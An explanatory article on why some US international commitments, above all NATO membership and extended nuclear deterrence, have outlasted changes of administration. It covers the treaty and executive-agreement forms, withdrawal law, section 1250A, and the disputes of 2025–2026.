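# US international commitments that survived every change of administration

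## How the United States makes and leaves international commitments

A few American commitments to other countries have lasted through every change of president and governing party since they began. The best known is membership of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the military alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European countries founded in 1949. Extended nuclear deterrence, or the nuclear umbrella, is closely tied to NATO and is the promise to use American nuclear weapons, if necessary, to defend an ally. The United States has also stayed in the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the protocol. These cooling gases do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate.

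Many other commitments have not lasted as long. Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016, and Donald Trump took it out in 2020. Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect on January 27, 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

The lasting commitments are unusual because they have survived so many party turnovers, which are changes of president that pass the White House from one party to the other. There have been eleven since NATO's founding.

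| Year | Outgoing president | Incoming president |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Harry Truman (Democrat) | Dwight Eisenhower (Republican) |
| 1961 | Dwight Eisenhower (Republican) | John F. Kennedy (Democrat) |
| 1969 | Lyndon Johnson (Democrat) | Richard Nixon (Republican) |
| 1977 | Gerald Ford (Republican) | Jimmy Carter (Democrat) |
| 1981 | Jimmy Carter (Democrat) | Ronald Reagan (Republican) |
| 1993 | George H. W. Bush (Republican) | Bill Clinton (Democrat) |
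| 2001 | Bill Clinton (Democrat) | George W. Bush (Republican) |
| 2009 | George W. Bush (Republican) | Barack Obama (Democrat) |
| 2017 | Barack Obama (Democrat) | Donald Trump (Republican) |
| 2021 | Donald Trump (Republican) | Joe Biden (Democrat) |
| 2025 | Joe Biden (Democrat) | Donald Trump (Republican) |

Counting from signature, the US commitment to NATO has survived eleven changes of party in the White House, the Nonproliferation Treaty nine, and the Montreal Protocol six. The Kigali Amendment has survived three since negotiators adopted it, but only one since the United States ratified it in 2022, so its record is thin by comparison.

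### Four forms of commitment

An American promise to a foreign government can take several legal forms, and the form determines who must agree to it. The Constitution provides for only one, the treaty. International lawyers use that word for any binding agreement, so Americans often call the constitutional kind an "Article II treaty", after the article that contains the procedure. The president's officials negotiate the text, two thirds of the senators present must consent (67 if all 100 attend), and the president then ratifies it. The Senate may attach conditions, which the president must accept in order to ratify. Presidents have traditionally used this form for mutual defense and arms control (Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, Congressional Research Service). The North Atlantic Treaty is an example. A later president who wants to leave such a treaty sends the other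 parties a notice of withdrawal.

Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90 percent of US international agreements are executive agreements, which bind the United States under international law but don't need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress approves some of these by statute, with ordinary majorities in both houses, either before or after the negotiations. The United States joined the World Health Organization (WHO) this way in 1948. WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, and the organization's principal legal officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the United States was the only member to reserve a right to leave. Congress attached conditions to that right, including a year's notice and payment of outstanding dues.

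The steps a later president must take to leave an agreement of this kind depend first on the terms of the statute. It is disputed whether the president also needs a new vote of Congress. In 2018 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind courts, concluded that Trump could leave the North American Free Trade Agreement on his own because the statute behind it did not restrict withdrawal. Critics replied that the Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce. Trump then negotiated a replacement agreement, so no court had to decide the question. The departure from WHO in January 2026 raised it again more sharply. The United States had given its year's notice but had not paid. The administration withdrew without an act of Congress, although Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law, argued to Fortune (2026)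 that a country that had joined by act of Congress needed one to leave.

A president can also make a "sole" executive agreement on his own constitutional authority, such as the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. Lawyers broadly accept that a later president can end one alone. The Paris Agreement is usually classified as a sole executive agreement, as it is in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026). This classification is slightly too simple, because the Obama administration never said publicly which powers it was relying on. The uncertainty made no difference to a successor, since none of the possible sources of authority (an earlier climate treaty, existing statutes, the president's own powers) restricted withdrawal. Other executive agreements draw their authority from an earlier treaty, and governments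 often use these to settle the details of activities and personnel at American bases abroad.

A political commitment is a promise between governments that is not legally binding. In the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, six powers including the United States offered relief from sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear program. Nobody signed the document, and its text refers to "voluntary measures". A later president can drop such a promise at any time without breaking international law, though other governments may retaliate politically. Trump dropped this one in 2018. Brookings classes the Iran deal as a sole executive agreement instead, but either way the president could withdraw from it on his own authority.

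### Notice and withdrawal

Most modern agreements have a clause stating how a party may withdraw, and many require advance notice, which for NATO is one year. If an agreement has no such clause, a country may still leave if all the other parties consent. It may also leave if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the text implies a right to it, in which case the default is 12 months' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*. A serious breach by another party or a fundamental change of circumstances can also be grounds for leaving.

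Notice periods can decide whether a withdrawal happens at all. In 2020 Trump gave a year's notice that the United States would leave WHO, but Biden took office before the year was up and canceled the notice on his first day. The Paris Agreement takes longer to leave. A party cannot give notice until three years after the agreement enters into force for it, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice. Since the agreement entered into force on November 4, 2016, the earliest the United States could leave was November 4, 2020, the day after that year's presidential election.

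Waiting periods protect a commitment less when a president acts early in a term. Biden's return to the Paris Agreement restarted the three-year wait before the United States could give notice of withdrawal, but that wait ended before Trump came back to office. The United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025) notification dates the second US withdrawal notice to January 27, 2025, one week into the new term, so the withdrawal would take effect before a successor could cancel it. Trump has since given notice of withdrawal from the agreement's parent treaty, the 1992 UN climate convention, to which the Senate had consented unanimously. That notice is dated February 27, 2026 and takes effect a year later, according to the United Nations (2026).

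Trump did not ask the Senate before giving that notice, and recent practice did not require him to. The Constitution says how to make treaties but not how to end them. Congress declared four treaties with France void in 1798, and for most of the nineteenth century Congress or the Senate either authorized a withdrawal beforehand or approved it afterward, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). In 1899 William McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without either. Later presidents also acted alone, and this became the norm over the twentieth century.

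Defenders of unilateral withdrawal by the president compare it with dismissing officials: the Senate must confirm many senior appointees, but the president can usually fire them without its consent. Opponents compare treaties with statutes. The Constitution makes both the supreme law of the land, and only the lawmaking process can repeal a statute, so they argue that one person should not be able to end a treaty either. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, has proposed a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving an agreement would require the same degree of approval as entering it. No court has adopted the rule, and the Supreme Court dismissed the only challenge that reached it, without deciding who holds the power. Congress has tried to settle the matter by statute for only one treaty, NATO's, in 2023.

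For now, a president can withdraw from a commitment with one signature, even if joining it required the votes of 67 senators. Rejoining may be nearly as easy as leaving. Nevitt and Patel, drawing on the legal scholar Jean Galbraith, argue that the Senate's 1992 consent to the climate convention is still valid because nothing in it limits the authorization to a single continuous membership. On that reading, a future president could rejoin the convention 90 days after filing the papers, and the Paris Agreement 30 days after that. They think this is the most likely route back, although no court has ruled on it and Congress could block it by passing a law.

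### Implementing statutes

Many international promises have no effect inside the United States until Congress passes an implementing statute, a law that turns the obligation into domestic duties. For instance, a treaty cannot by itself take money out of the Treasury, and lower courts have suggested that it cannot by itself create crimes.

A president can withdraw from a treaty by sending a letter, but repealing a law takes a new bill, which must pass both houses of Congress and be signed by the president, or win two thirds of each house to override a veto. In the Senate, a minority can usually block a bill unless 60 members vote to end debate. The statute therefore stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, and it can stay in force after the United States leaves the treaty. Suppose a treaty requires each party to halve its use of a chemical, and Congress orders the Environmental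 Protection Agency to ration it among American companies. If a new president withdraws from the treaty, the country's duty to the other parties ends after the notice period, but the law still limits companies to their rations.

How well a statute protects a commitment depends on its wording. Congress has written several laws implementing trade agreements so that their provisions lapse on the day the agreement ends. A statute can also work against a commitment. As part of the Iran deal, the president waived some sanctions that Congress had written into law, but each waiver lasted only between 120 days and a year. Trump could restore those sanctions without a new law by not renewing the waivers.

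### Formal survival and performance

The government can stop honoring a commitment that remains legally in force, so each case needs separate measures of formal survival and performance. A commitment formally survives if the United States remains legally or officially bound by it and has not given notice of withdrawal. Performance is the degree to which the United States does what it promised, such as paying, deploying forces or enforcing rules.

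A commitment can formally survive after a government stops fulfilling it. Suppose ten countries each pay $10 million a year into a common fund, and a new government in one of them stops paying without giving notice of withdrawal. The country is still legally a member, but the fund now receives $90 million a year instead of $100 million. Similarly, a statute that implements a commitment can remain in force after the responsible agency stops enforcing it.

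The US withdrawal from WHO included a year roughly like this. According to the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the United States stopped funding the organization and withdrew all its personnel during the notice period, while it was still legally a member. WHO documents put the unpaid dues for 2024 and 2025 at $260 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M*. Some of that debt was for 2024, the year before Trump gave notice, so a missed payment doesn't always mean that a government intends to leave. Scientific American reported that the United States also sent no delegation to the 2025 UN climate talks in Brazil, although it was still a party to the climate convention and had not yet given notice.

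In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected with the United Nations. For the UN bodies, he defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows (Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026)). Several of them, such as the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, are offices that countries don't join separately, so the United States can change only its participation or funding.

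The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the source of the 12-month default, but American courts and officials generally treat much of it as a statement of the law.

### Four candidate features

Four features might plausibly help a commitment last.

A *bipartisan constituency* is a body of organized supporters with influence in both parties. It must include people or groups, such as legislators, officers, company lobbyists or campaign groups, who will press their own party's president when the commitment is in danger. A favorable opinion poll is not enough. Votes in Congress that split both parties, or unite them, are the easiest evidence to find.

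*Domestic industry benefit* is the profit or market access that American firms would not have without the commitment. It can help create a constituency for the commitment if the firms lobby both parties, but firms can also profit from the commitment without defending it.

*Treaty form* means that the commitment is an Article II treaty. It is the simplest of the four to check, although allies may believe the United States has promised more than the text the Senate approved contains.

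*Institutional embedding* refers to the offices, budgets, bases, plans and routines that carry out a commitment and that someone would have to dismantle to end it. An alliance with a joint headquarters and troops stationed abroad has a lot of it, while a joint declaration with no staff or budget has almost none.

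## NATO membership since 1949

The twelve founding members of NATO signed the North Atlantic Treaty in Washington on April 4, 1949. In Article 5 the members agree that an armed attack on one or more of them in Europe or North America "shall be considered an attack against them all". Each member must then help by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". It may choose to send an army, or only to send ammunition and impose sanctions on the attacker. The allies have invoked Article 5 once, on behalf of the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

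American senators are largely responsible for the treaty's loose wording. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The North Atlantic Treaty* (2025), the State Department consulted the Senate Foreign Relations Committee closely during the negotiations, and several senators pressed for broad language so that Congress would keep a say in how the country responded to an attack. They also secured a change to Article 11, under which allies carry out the treaty "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes". Article 3 commits allies to "maintain and develop" their capacity to resist attack, but it sets no level of spending or number of troops. The treaty also omits much of what allies now think of as the American commitment, including the troops in Europe, the American supreme commander and the sharing of nuclear weapons.

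Article 13 lets any member leave one year after giving notice, once the treaty has been in force for twenty years. The United States has been free to leave since August 1969, but no member has ever done so. Notice goes to the US government, which keeps the treaty's official papers and informs the other members, so a US president would in effect notify the State Department.

### How the commitment became bipartisan

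The United States had not belonged to a peacetime alliance with a European country since its pact with France ended in 1800. In 1948 Harry Truman, a Democrat, needed a Republican-majority Senate to accept one. His officials drafted a resolution with Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, who had opposed American involvement in Europe's wars until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The Senate adopted the Vandenberg Resolution on June 11, 1948, with few votes against. It advised the president to associate the United States with regional defense arrangements "by constitutional process".

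The resolution was not binding, but through it Senate Republicans endorsed the idea of an alliance before the treaty talks opened in July 1948, and five months before a presidential election that most observers expected their party to win. After Truman won, he could send the Senate a treaty that Republicans had helped to design. The Senate consented on July 21, 1949, by 82 votes to 13, with 50 Democrats and 32 Republicans in favor. Eleven of the 13 opponents were Republicans.

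One of the eleven was Robert Taft of Ohio, the leader of the party's conservatives. He mainly objected that the treaty would oblige the United States to arm Western Europe. By 1951 he was the favorite for the next Republican presidential nomination. Dwight Eisenhower, about to leave for Europe as the alliance's first supreme commander, met him privately and asked him to support the defense of Western Europe. By Eisenhower's later account, he had a statement in his pocket ruling himself out as a candidate, and he tore it up when Taft would not commit. Eisenhower narrowly beat Taft at the Republican convention in July 1952 and won the presidency that November.

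Taft might well have kept the treaty as president, since Article 13 did not allow members to withdraw for another seventeen years, but he wanted far fewer American soldiers in Europe than Truman or Eisenhower did. Instead, Eisenhower, NATO's former commander, became president in the first change of party since the alliance was founded. Opponents of membership did not have as good a chance of winning the presidency again for more than sixty years.

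### Near-failures before 2025

The first serious fight was over stationing American troops in Europe. In 1949 Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, assured senators that the treaty would not require the United States to keep substantial forces there. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Truman decided to send such forces to Europe without asking Congress. In January 1951 Kenneth Wherry of Nebraska, the Republican leader in the Senate, proposed a resolution against assigning ground troops to Europe until Congress had set a policy, and Senator Robert Taft argued that the president had no power to send them on his own.

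Three months of hearings and debate followed. Eisenhower came home to argue for the deployment, and George Marshall, the secretary of defense, disclosed that the plan would add four divisions to the two already in Germany, a smaller force than many critics had feared. On April 4 the Senate approved the four divisions by 69 votes to 21 and added a nonbinding request that the president get congressional approval before sending more. American strength in Europe passed 400,000 later in the decade.

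Mike Mansfield of Montana, the Democratic majority leader, led the next attempt. From 1966 he introduced a series of resolutions calling for a substantial reduction of American forces in Europe, arguing that Western Europe was now rich enough to defend itself and that the deployment was draining dollars abroad. In May 1971 he went further with an amendment to a bill extending the draft, which would have halved the force of about 300,000 by the end of the year. Richard Nixon's administration recruited former presidents, secretaries of state and NATO commanders from both parties to speak against it. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev also helped, no doubt unintentionally, by offering talks on mutual troop cuts a few days before the vote. Opponents could now argue that Mansfield's amendment would withdraw troops for nothing when the Soviet Union might agree to cuts in return. The Senate rejected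 the amendment by 61 votes to 36.

Senator Mike Mansfield came closer to forcing a withdrawal in September 1973, when the Senate narrowly passed a 40 percent cut in troops stationed overseas and then reversed itself later the same day. Talks with the Soviet bloc on mutual reductions opened in Vienna the following month, which gave opponents of unilateral cuts a lasting argument. Complaints about European defense spending continued. In 1984 Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat and a firm supporter of NATO, proposed withdrawing up to 90,000 troops unless the allies spent more, and 41 senators voted with him.

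These proposals would have reduced what the United States did in NATO, but none would have ended its membership. In each case, presidents and former officials of both parties defended the commitment against members of Congress. Under Donald Trump, it was members of Congress who defended the commitment against the president.

At NATO's Brussels summit in July 2018, Trump threatened that the United States might go its own way if the allies did not spend more. The New York Times reported the following January that he had told aides several times in 2018 that he wanted to withdraw. Congress had little law it could use to stop him, but both chambers voted to show their opposition. The Senate passed a motion supporting the alliance by 97 to 2 as the summit began, and in January 2019 the House voted 357 to 22 for a bill to bar the use of federal money for a withdrawal, though it never became law.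 Trump gave no notice of withdrawal. His advisers argued against leaving, and he could present the allies' rising budgets as a victory, but it is hard to tell how close he came to withdrawing.

In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would move about 12,000 troops out of Germany, a third of the force there. Congress wrote a delay into that year's defense authorization act, the annual law that sets military policy. Trump vetoed the act for this and several other reasons, but both houses overrode him, the only time they did so in his first term. The delay lasted long enough for Joe Biden to take office and cancel the move.

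### What someone would have to dismantle

The treaty itself set up little more than a council. The allies created the permanent military organization during the Korean War, when they feared a similar attack in Europe. Its Supreme Allied Commander Europe has always been an American officer, who also heads the United States European Command. General Alexus Grynkewich of the US Air Force holds both posts today. If the United States left NATO, it would have to separate two jobs that one officer and overlapping staffs have done together for decades.

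About 80,000 American troops are in Europe, mostly in Britain, Germany and Italy, according to Cook's *'European Hunger Games'* (2026). Their bases also serve operations in the Middle East and Africa, so the Pentagon has its own reasons to keep them. But using the bases for such operations depends on the host countries' permission, as the war with Iran showed in 2026.

Congress has also passed laws that pay for the American share of NATO's common budget, require the president to appoint an ambassador to the alliance, create special visas for NATO staff and speed up arms sales to members. The Congressional Research Service notes that withdrawal would not repeal any of these laws, so Congress would have to review them one by one.

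The United States supplied 64 percent of the arms that European NATO members imported between 2020 and 2024, up from 52 percent in the previous five years, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Common equipment and joint planning encourage these purchases, but the sales don't depend entirely on membership. Switzerland, which is not a member, has also ordered American F-35 fighters. Membership therefore benefits American arms manufacturers, but this probably matters less than the military benefit.

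The Senate has also had to recommit itself repeatedly, by a two-thirds vote each time, because each new member extends the territory that Article 5 covers. It has approved every enlargement as NATO grew from 12 members to 32, by wide margins in the recorded votes since the Cold War.

| Year of Senate vote | New members | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland | 80 | 19 |
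| 2003 | Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | 96 | 0 |
| 2017 | Montenegro | 97 | 2 |
| 2019 | North Macedonia | 91 | 2 |
| 2022 | Finland, Sweden | 95 | 1 |

Voters are more divided than senators. In an April 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 75 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners had a favorable opinion of NATO, compared with 43 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners. The Republican figure had been 49 percent a year earlier. Someone with an unfavorable opinion of NATO may still not want the United States to leave it. The survey also came before Trump's second term and the quarrel over Iran, so it doesn't measure their effect. But even then, a Republican president who attacked the alliance had many of his party's voters on his side, though not most of its senators.

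### Section 1250A

In December 2023, Congress passed the first law forbidding a president to leave a treaty on his own, section 1250A of the defense authorization act for 2024. Barnabi's *NDAA 2024 includes legislation to prevent U.S. presidents withdrawing from NATO* reports that Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, wrote it. Rubio became Trump's secretary of state in 2025. According to the text in the U.S. Code, the president may not "suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" from the North Atlantic Treaty unless two thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes an act allowing it. No federal money may support a decision to leave without that approval. The president must also consult the foreign affairs committees of both houses and notify them in writing at least 180 days before acting.

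The Justice Department had already taken the opposite position. In 2019 Congress required the executive branch to give it 120 days' notice before announcing a withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly unarmed surveillance flights over one another's territory. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal in 2020 without observing that period. The department's Office of Legal Counsel then declared the requirement unconstitutional, arguing that only the president can decide to leave a treaty. Earlier administrations had claimed only that a president could leave when Congress had not restricted him. The Congressional Research Service found no earlier public claim of exclusive power, and no administration has since withdrawn the opinion.

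If a president sent the notice anyway, other governments would probably accept it, since international law generally recognizes a head of state's authority to leave a treaty that permits withdrawal. Any remedy would have to come from American courts, where a plaintiff would face several obstacles before a judge considered who was right.

Courts sometimes decline a case because they regard it as a "political question" for the president and Congress to settle. Four Supreme Court justices took that view in *Goldwater v. Carter* in 1979, when members of Congress sued over Jimmy Carter's decision to end the defense treaty with Taiwan. Lewis Powell cast the fifth vote for dismissal on the narrower ground that Congress as a body had not formally opposed Carter. If it had, he wrote, the Court would have had a duty to decide. Section 1250A is the kind of formal opposition Powell found missing. In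 2012, in a dispute over whether passports could list Jerusalem as part of Israel, the Court ruled that deciding whether a statute is constitutional is ordinary work for judges, even when the statute concerns foreign policy.

Standing is a harder obstacle, because a plaintiff must show a concrete personal injury and the loss of an alliance falls on the whole country. Individual members of Congress usually fail this test. A chamber that sues as an institution has a better chance, since it can argue that the president has nullified its vote. An early Senate version of section 1250A set up a procedure for authorizing such a suit, but negotiators from the two houses dropped it from the final text. A company that lost simplified access to NATO contracts might also have standing, though nobody has tested the idea.

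If a court reached the merits, it would probably start from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in a 1952 case about Truman's seizure of steel mills. Jackson wrote that presidential power is "at its lowest ebb" when a president defies the expressed will of Congress. The president can then win only if the Constitution gives him the power exclusively. Supporters of section 1250A point out that the Constitution has no provision for leaving treaties, that it makes entering them a shared power, and that presidents and Congress also shared the power to leave them for most of the nineteenth century. The best precedent for the president is the second ruling in the Jerusalem passport case, in 2015. The Court struck down the statute, holding that only the president can recognize foreign governments, although the Constitution does not expressly give him that exclusive power either.

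Past practice is ambiguous too. Persuasion's *Can Congress Prevent Trump From Exiting NATO?* counts more than a hundred treaties that the United States has left unilaterally, but before the Open Skies withdrawal Congress had seldom restricted such exits and had never forbidden one outright. Congress seems to have the better argument on the text, but the president has the practical advantage because he can act first and leave others to find a plaintiff.

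Article 13 requires a year's notice, which limits that advantage by giving courts time to act. Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029, so he would have to give notice by January 20, 2028 to complete a withdrawal himself. If he also followed section 1250A's notification rule, he would have to inform Congress by late July 2027.

### The floor under troop numbers

Congress dealt with soldiers in section 1249 of the defense authorization act for 2026; section 1250A does not mention them. The House passed the act by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and Trump signed it on December 18, 2025. These margins are only indirect evidence of support for NATO, since the act covered $901 billion of defense spending.

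According to *US defence budget for 2026* (2025), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, the Pentagon may not keep fewer than 76,000 American troops in Europe for more than 45 days until it has assessed the effect on national security, consulted other agencies and reported to Congress. It must then wait another 60 days. The same conditions apply to giving up the post of supreme commander. The report must also explain how the Pentagon consulted NATO members and how a cut would affect the alliance's war plans, according to Stars and Stripes (2025).

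An administration could go below this so-called floor without congressional approval by completing the paperwork and waiting. Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026) points out that Congress attached the restriction to money for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on September 30. Unless Congress carries the limit into later funding, lawyers for the administration could also argue that it has lapsed.

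In 1951, senators wanted to stop the president from sending troops to Europe without their consent, and senators now want to stop a president from withdrawing troops from there. Opponents of both efforts have argued that the president, as commander in chief, decides where forces go.

### Spending and Greenland

Eisenhower warned the allies in 1953 that American resources could run out, and most later presidents asked them to spend more on defense. Trump went further by making protection conditional. Lawfare reported that at a rally in February 2024 he said he had once told an ally's leader that he would not defend a country that didn't pay, and would encourage Russia to do "whatever the hell they want". In June 2025, after returning to office, he said on his way to NATO's summit in The Hague that his commitment to Article 5 depended on how one defined the article.

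The summit went well for Trump. Members promised to spend 5 percent of their national income on defense and related needs by 2035, and all 32 now meet the older target of 2 percent. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also gave them reason to spend more, but James Lindsay, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026), gives Trump much of the credit. Trump declared after the meeting that the alliance was "not a ripoff". The United States is also still below the new target. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts its recommended budget, the largest annual one in American history after inflation, at 3.22 percent of national income. The gap is smaller than it looks, because only 3.5 percent of the 5 percent target is for core military spending, and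 the other 1.5 percent is for related needs such as infrastructure.

The next crisis began in January 2026, when Trump renewed his demand that Denmark, a founding member of NATO, give up Greenland and threatened tariffs on eight European allies that opposed him. Article 5 covers Greenland, but the treaty has no procedure for one member threatening another. Mette Frederiksen, the Danish prime minister, said an American attack on an ally would end NATO. On January 21, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Trump ruled out force, met NATO secretary general Mark Rutte, and dropped the tariff threat, citing the outline of a future agreement. NATO was not among the 66 international bodies he had ordered the United States to leave earlier that month.

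### The Iran war and the threat to leave

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026 without consulting NATO. Several allies then restricted the use of their bases. According to Cook, Italy refused to let bombers bound for the Middle East land in Sicily after American officials reportedly failed to ask permission. Spain closed its airspace to aircraft involved in the war and barred them from two jointly run bases. Britain at first allowed only a narrow set of defensive missions, then agreed in March to let American forces strike Iranian missile sites used against ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Trump wanted the allies to help reopen the strait, which is the passage out of the Persian Gulf.

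On April 1 Trump spoke of his "disgust" with NATO over Hormuz and told reporters that he was "absolutely" considering taking the United States out. Many people expected him to announce a withdrawal in a televised address that evening, but he did not. His case against the allies was weak under the treaty. Its guarantee covers attacks on members in Europe, North America and the North Atlantic area, and it does not oblige anyone to join a war that another member starts. Lindsay, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that Eisenhower declined to rescue French forces at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954, and two years later forced Britain and France to abandon their attack on Egypt.

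The administration cut troops in Europe instead. After a dispute with Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, over his comments on the war, defense officials said they would remove about 5,000 soldiers from Germany. In May, a brigade of roughly 4,000 soldiers did not leave Texas for Poland as planned, and several hundred soldiers from a long-range artillery unit did not go to Germany.

### The review of forces in Europe

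On June 18, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a six-month review of American forces and bases in Europe, at a meeting where he also called some allies "shameful" (CBS News' *Hegseth announces review of U.S. forces in Europe, blasts "shameful" NATO allies*). Officials began the review on July 27, after a summit in Ankara. Trump had planned to hold the allies to their spending promises at the summit, according to AP's *Trump won big spending promises from NATO last year* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, described the review's aim as Europe "taking primary responsibility for its conventional defense" (Hürriyet Daily News' *US begins review of force presence in Europe*).

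In August the Pentagon sent allied governments a questionnaire about their military budgets, defense industries and what they could contribute to joint operations. An American officer who had seen it told Cook that it also asked under what conditions they would let American forces use their bases and airspace. The allies began to compete, with Poland and Romania presenting themselves as the best hosts for American troops and Estonia bidding against Lithuania. A former Lithuanian ambassador to NATO had already compared the contest to *The Hunger Games*, in which young people fight to the death.

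Stewart (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Pentagon's NATO review preparing troop options for Hegseth by November 6* that staff would prepare at least four sets of options. In September, NBC reported that some of the options would withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 troops. That would leave 40,000 to 55,000, far below 76,000. The administration called the reports incorrect because it had made no final plan.

Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a South Carolina Republican, responded with another bill, the NATO Shield Act, which they introduced in the House on September 24. *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill* (Raufoglu, 2026) reports that the bill would require a president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering a withdrawal and to report on its legal basis and likely consequences, and that any action to withdraw would end after 30 days unless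 Congress approved it. The bill treats leaving NATO as a decision about war, which gives Congress a stronger constitutional footing than treaty-making alone. It also provides for expedited court review, an attempt to repair the weakness that negotiators left in section 1250A, although Congress can't give a plaintiff standing when the Constitution's requirements are not met. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

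Administration officials told Raufoglu in early October that they had "no plans" to abandon allies or focus on leaving. They added that Washington would "re-evaluate" relations with members that denied it bases or airspace in future operations. Later that month, the Lithuanian news site 15min's *„Politico“: pralaimėjimas rinkimuose gali paskatinti Trumpą suduoti skaudų smūgį NATO* relayed a Politico report that a Republican defeat in the November midterm elections might lead Trump to take steps that would greatly weaken NATO. The Republicans lost, but by December 1 the Pentagon had announced no cuts beyond those of the spring. Its review was late, and European officials had heard rumors that the reductions would be smaller than they first feared. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who supports NATO, complained in November that the Pentagon had not kept Congress informed.

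### Emptying the alliance without leaving it

The United States remains a full member and has given no notice of withdrawal. Critics say this matters less than it seems, because a president could make membership worthless while leaving the treaty in place. Lindsay argues in his Council on Foreign Relations article that NATO works only if its members and their enemies believe the allies will act when challenged. French President Emmanuel Macron similarly said, the day after Trump's threat, that daily doubts about a country's commitment drain the alliance of substance.

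The treaty's text supports this objection. Since each member takes the action "it deems necessary", a president could answer a Russian attack on Estonia with a shipment of supplies and claim to have complied, and no statute can make him fight. Section 1250A forbids him to "suspend" the treaty. A formal declaration that the United States no longer considered itself bound might well count as suspension, but a remark to reporters would not. The troop limit offers some protection against a sudden departure, but it is procedural and may have expired.

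Still, formal membership affects what a later president can do. A new administration can send back a brigade or restate a promise within weeks, as Biden did when he canceled the withdrawal from Germany, but rejoining NATO after a formal exit would be much harder. Even if the Senate's 1949 consent remained valid, Article 10 lets the members invite only "any other European State" to join, and only by unanimous agreement. The other 31 members would probably have to amend the treaty or write a new one to readmit the United States.

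In 1966 Charles de Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's integrated command and ordered allied troops and headquarters out of France. France stayed in the treaty, remained bound by Article 5, and continued to plan with the allies for a war in Germany. It rejoined the command in 2009. The alliance survived because the United States could make up for what France withdrew. If the United States did the same, no other member could fill the gap quickly, so European governments treat the size of the American force as almost as important a measure of the US commitment as the treaty.

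## The promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons

The American commitment to defend NATO members includes the possible use of nuclear weapons, and the United States has given similar assurances to Japan, South Korea and Australia. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Extended Deterrence and Regional Nuclear Capabilities* (2026) puts the number of protected "allies and partners" at over 30. Presidents of both parties have kept the promise since the early Cold War, although no treaty contains it.

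Ordinary nuclear deterrence protects the country that owns the weapons. Extending it to another country is harder, because the protector has to risk its own cities. An American president who used nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet invasion of West Germany would have risked a Soviet strike on the United States. When Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy in 1961 whether he would really trade New York for Paris, France was already building its own bombs.

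The threat of nuclear retaliation can deter an enemy who thinks it is probably a bluff. Suppose an attacker expects to gain G by conquering an ally, expects to lose L if the United States responds with nuclear weapons, and puts the chance of that response at p. Attacking looks worthwhile only if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which means p must be below G/(G + L). If the loss would be 19 times the gain, attacking is not worthwhile when the chance of retaliation is above 5 percent.

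Reassuring allies is harder than deterring an adversary, because the allies would suffer the war if deterrence failed. Denis Healey, Britain's defense secretary in the 1960s, reckoned that the promise needed only 5 percent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. Many of the arrangements that support the promise are meant to provide this extra reassurance.

### What the treaties say

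The United States signed defense treaties with Australia and New Zealand in 1951 (the ANZUS pact), South Korea in 1953 and Japan in 1960. All three are treaties under Article II of the Constitution, and their central clauses are nearly identical. Each party accepts that an armed attack on the other in the area the treaty covers would also threaten its own security. It undertakes to "act to meet the common danger", but only by the procedures its own constitution requires. Neither these treaties nor the North Atlantic Treaty commits the United States to using nuclear weapons. A president could comply with all of them by sending conventional forces, or arguably by doing less.

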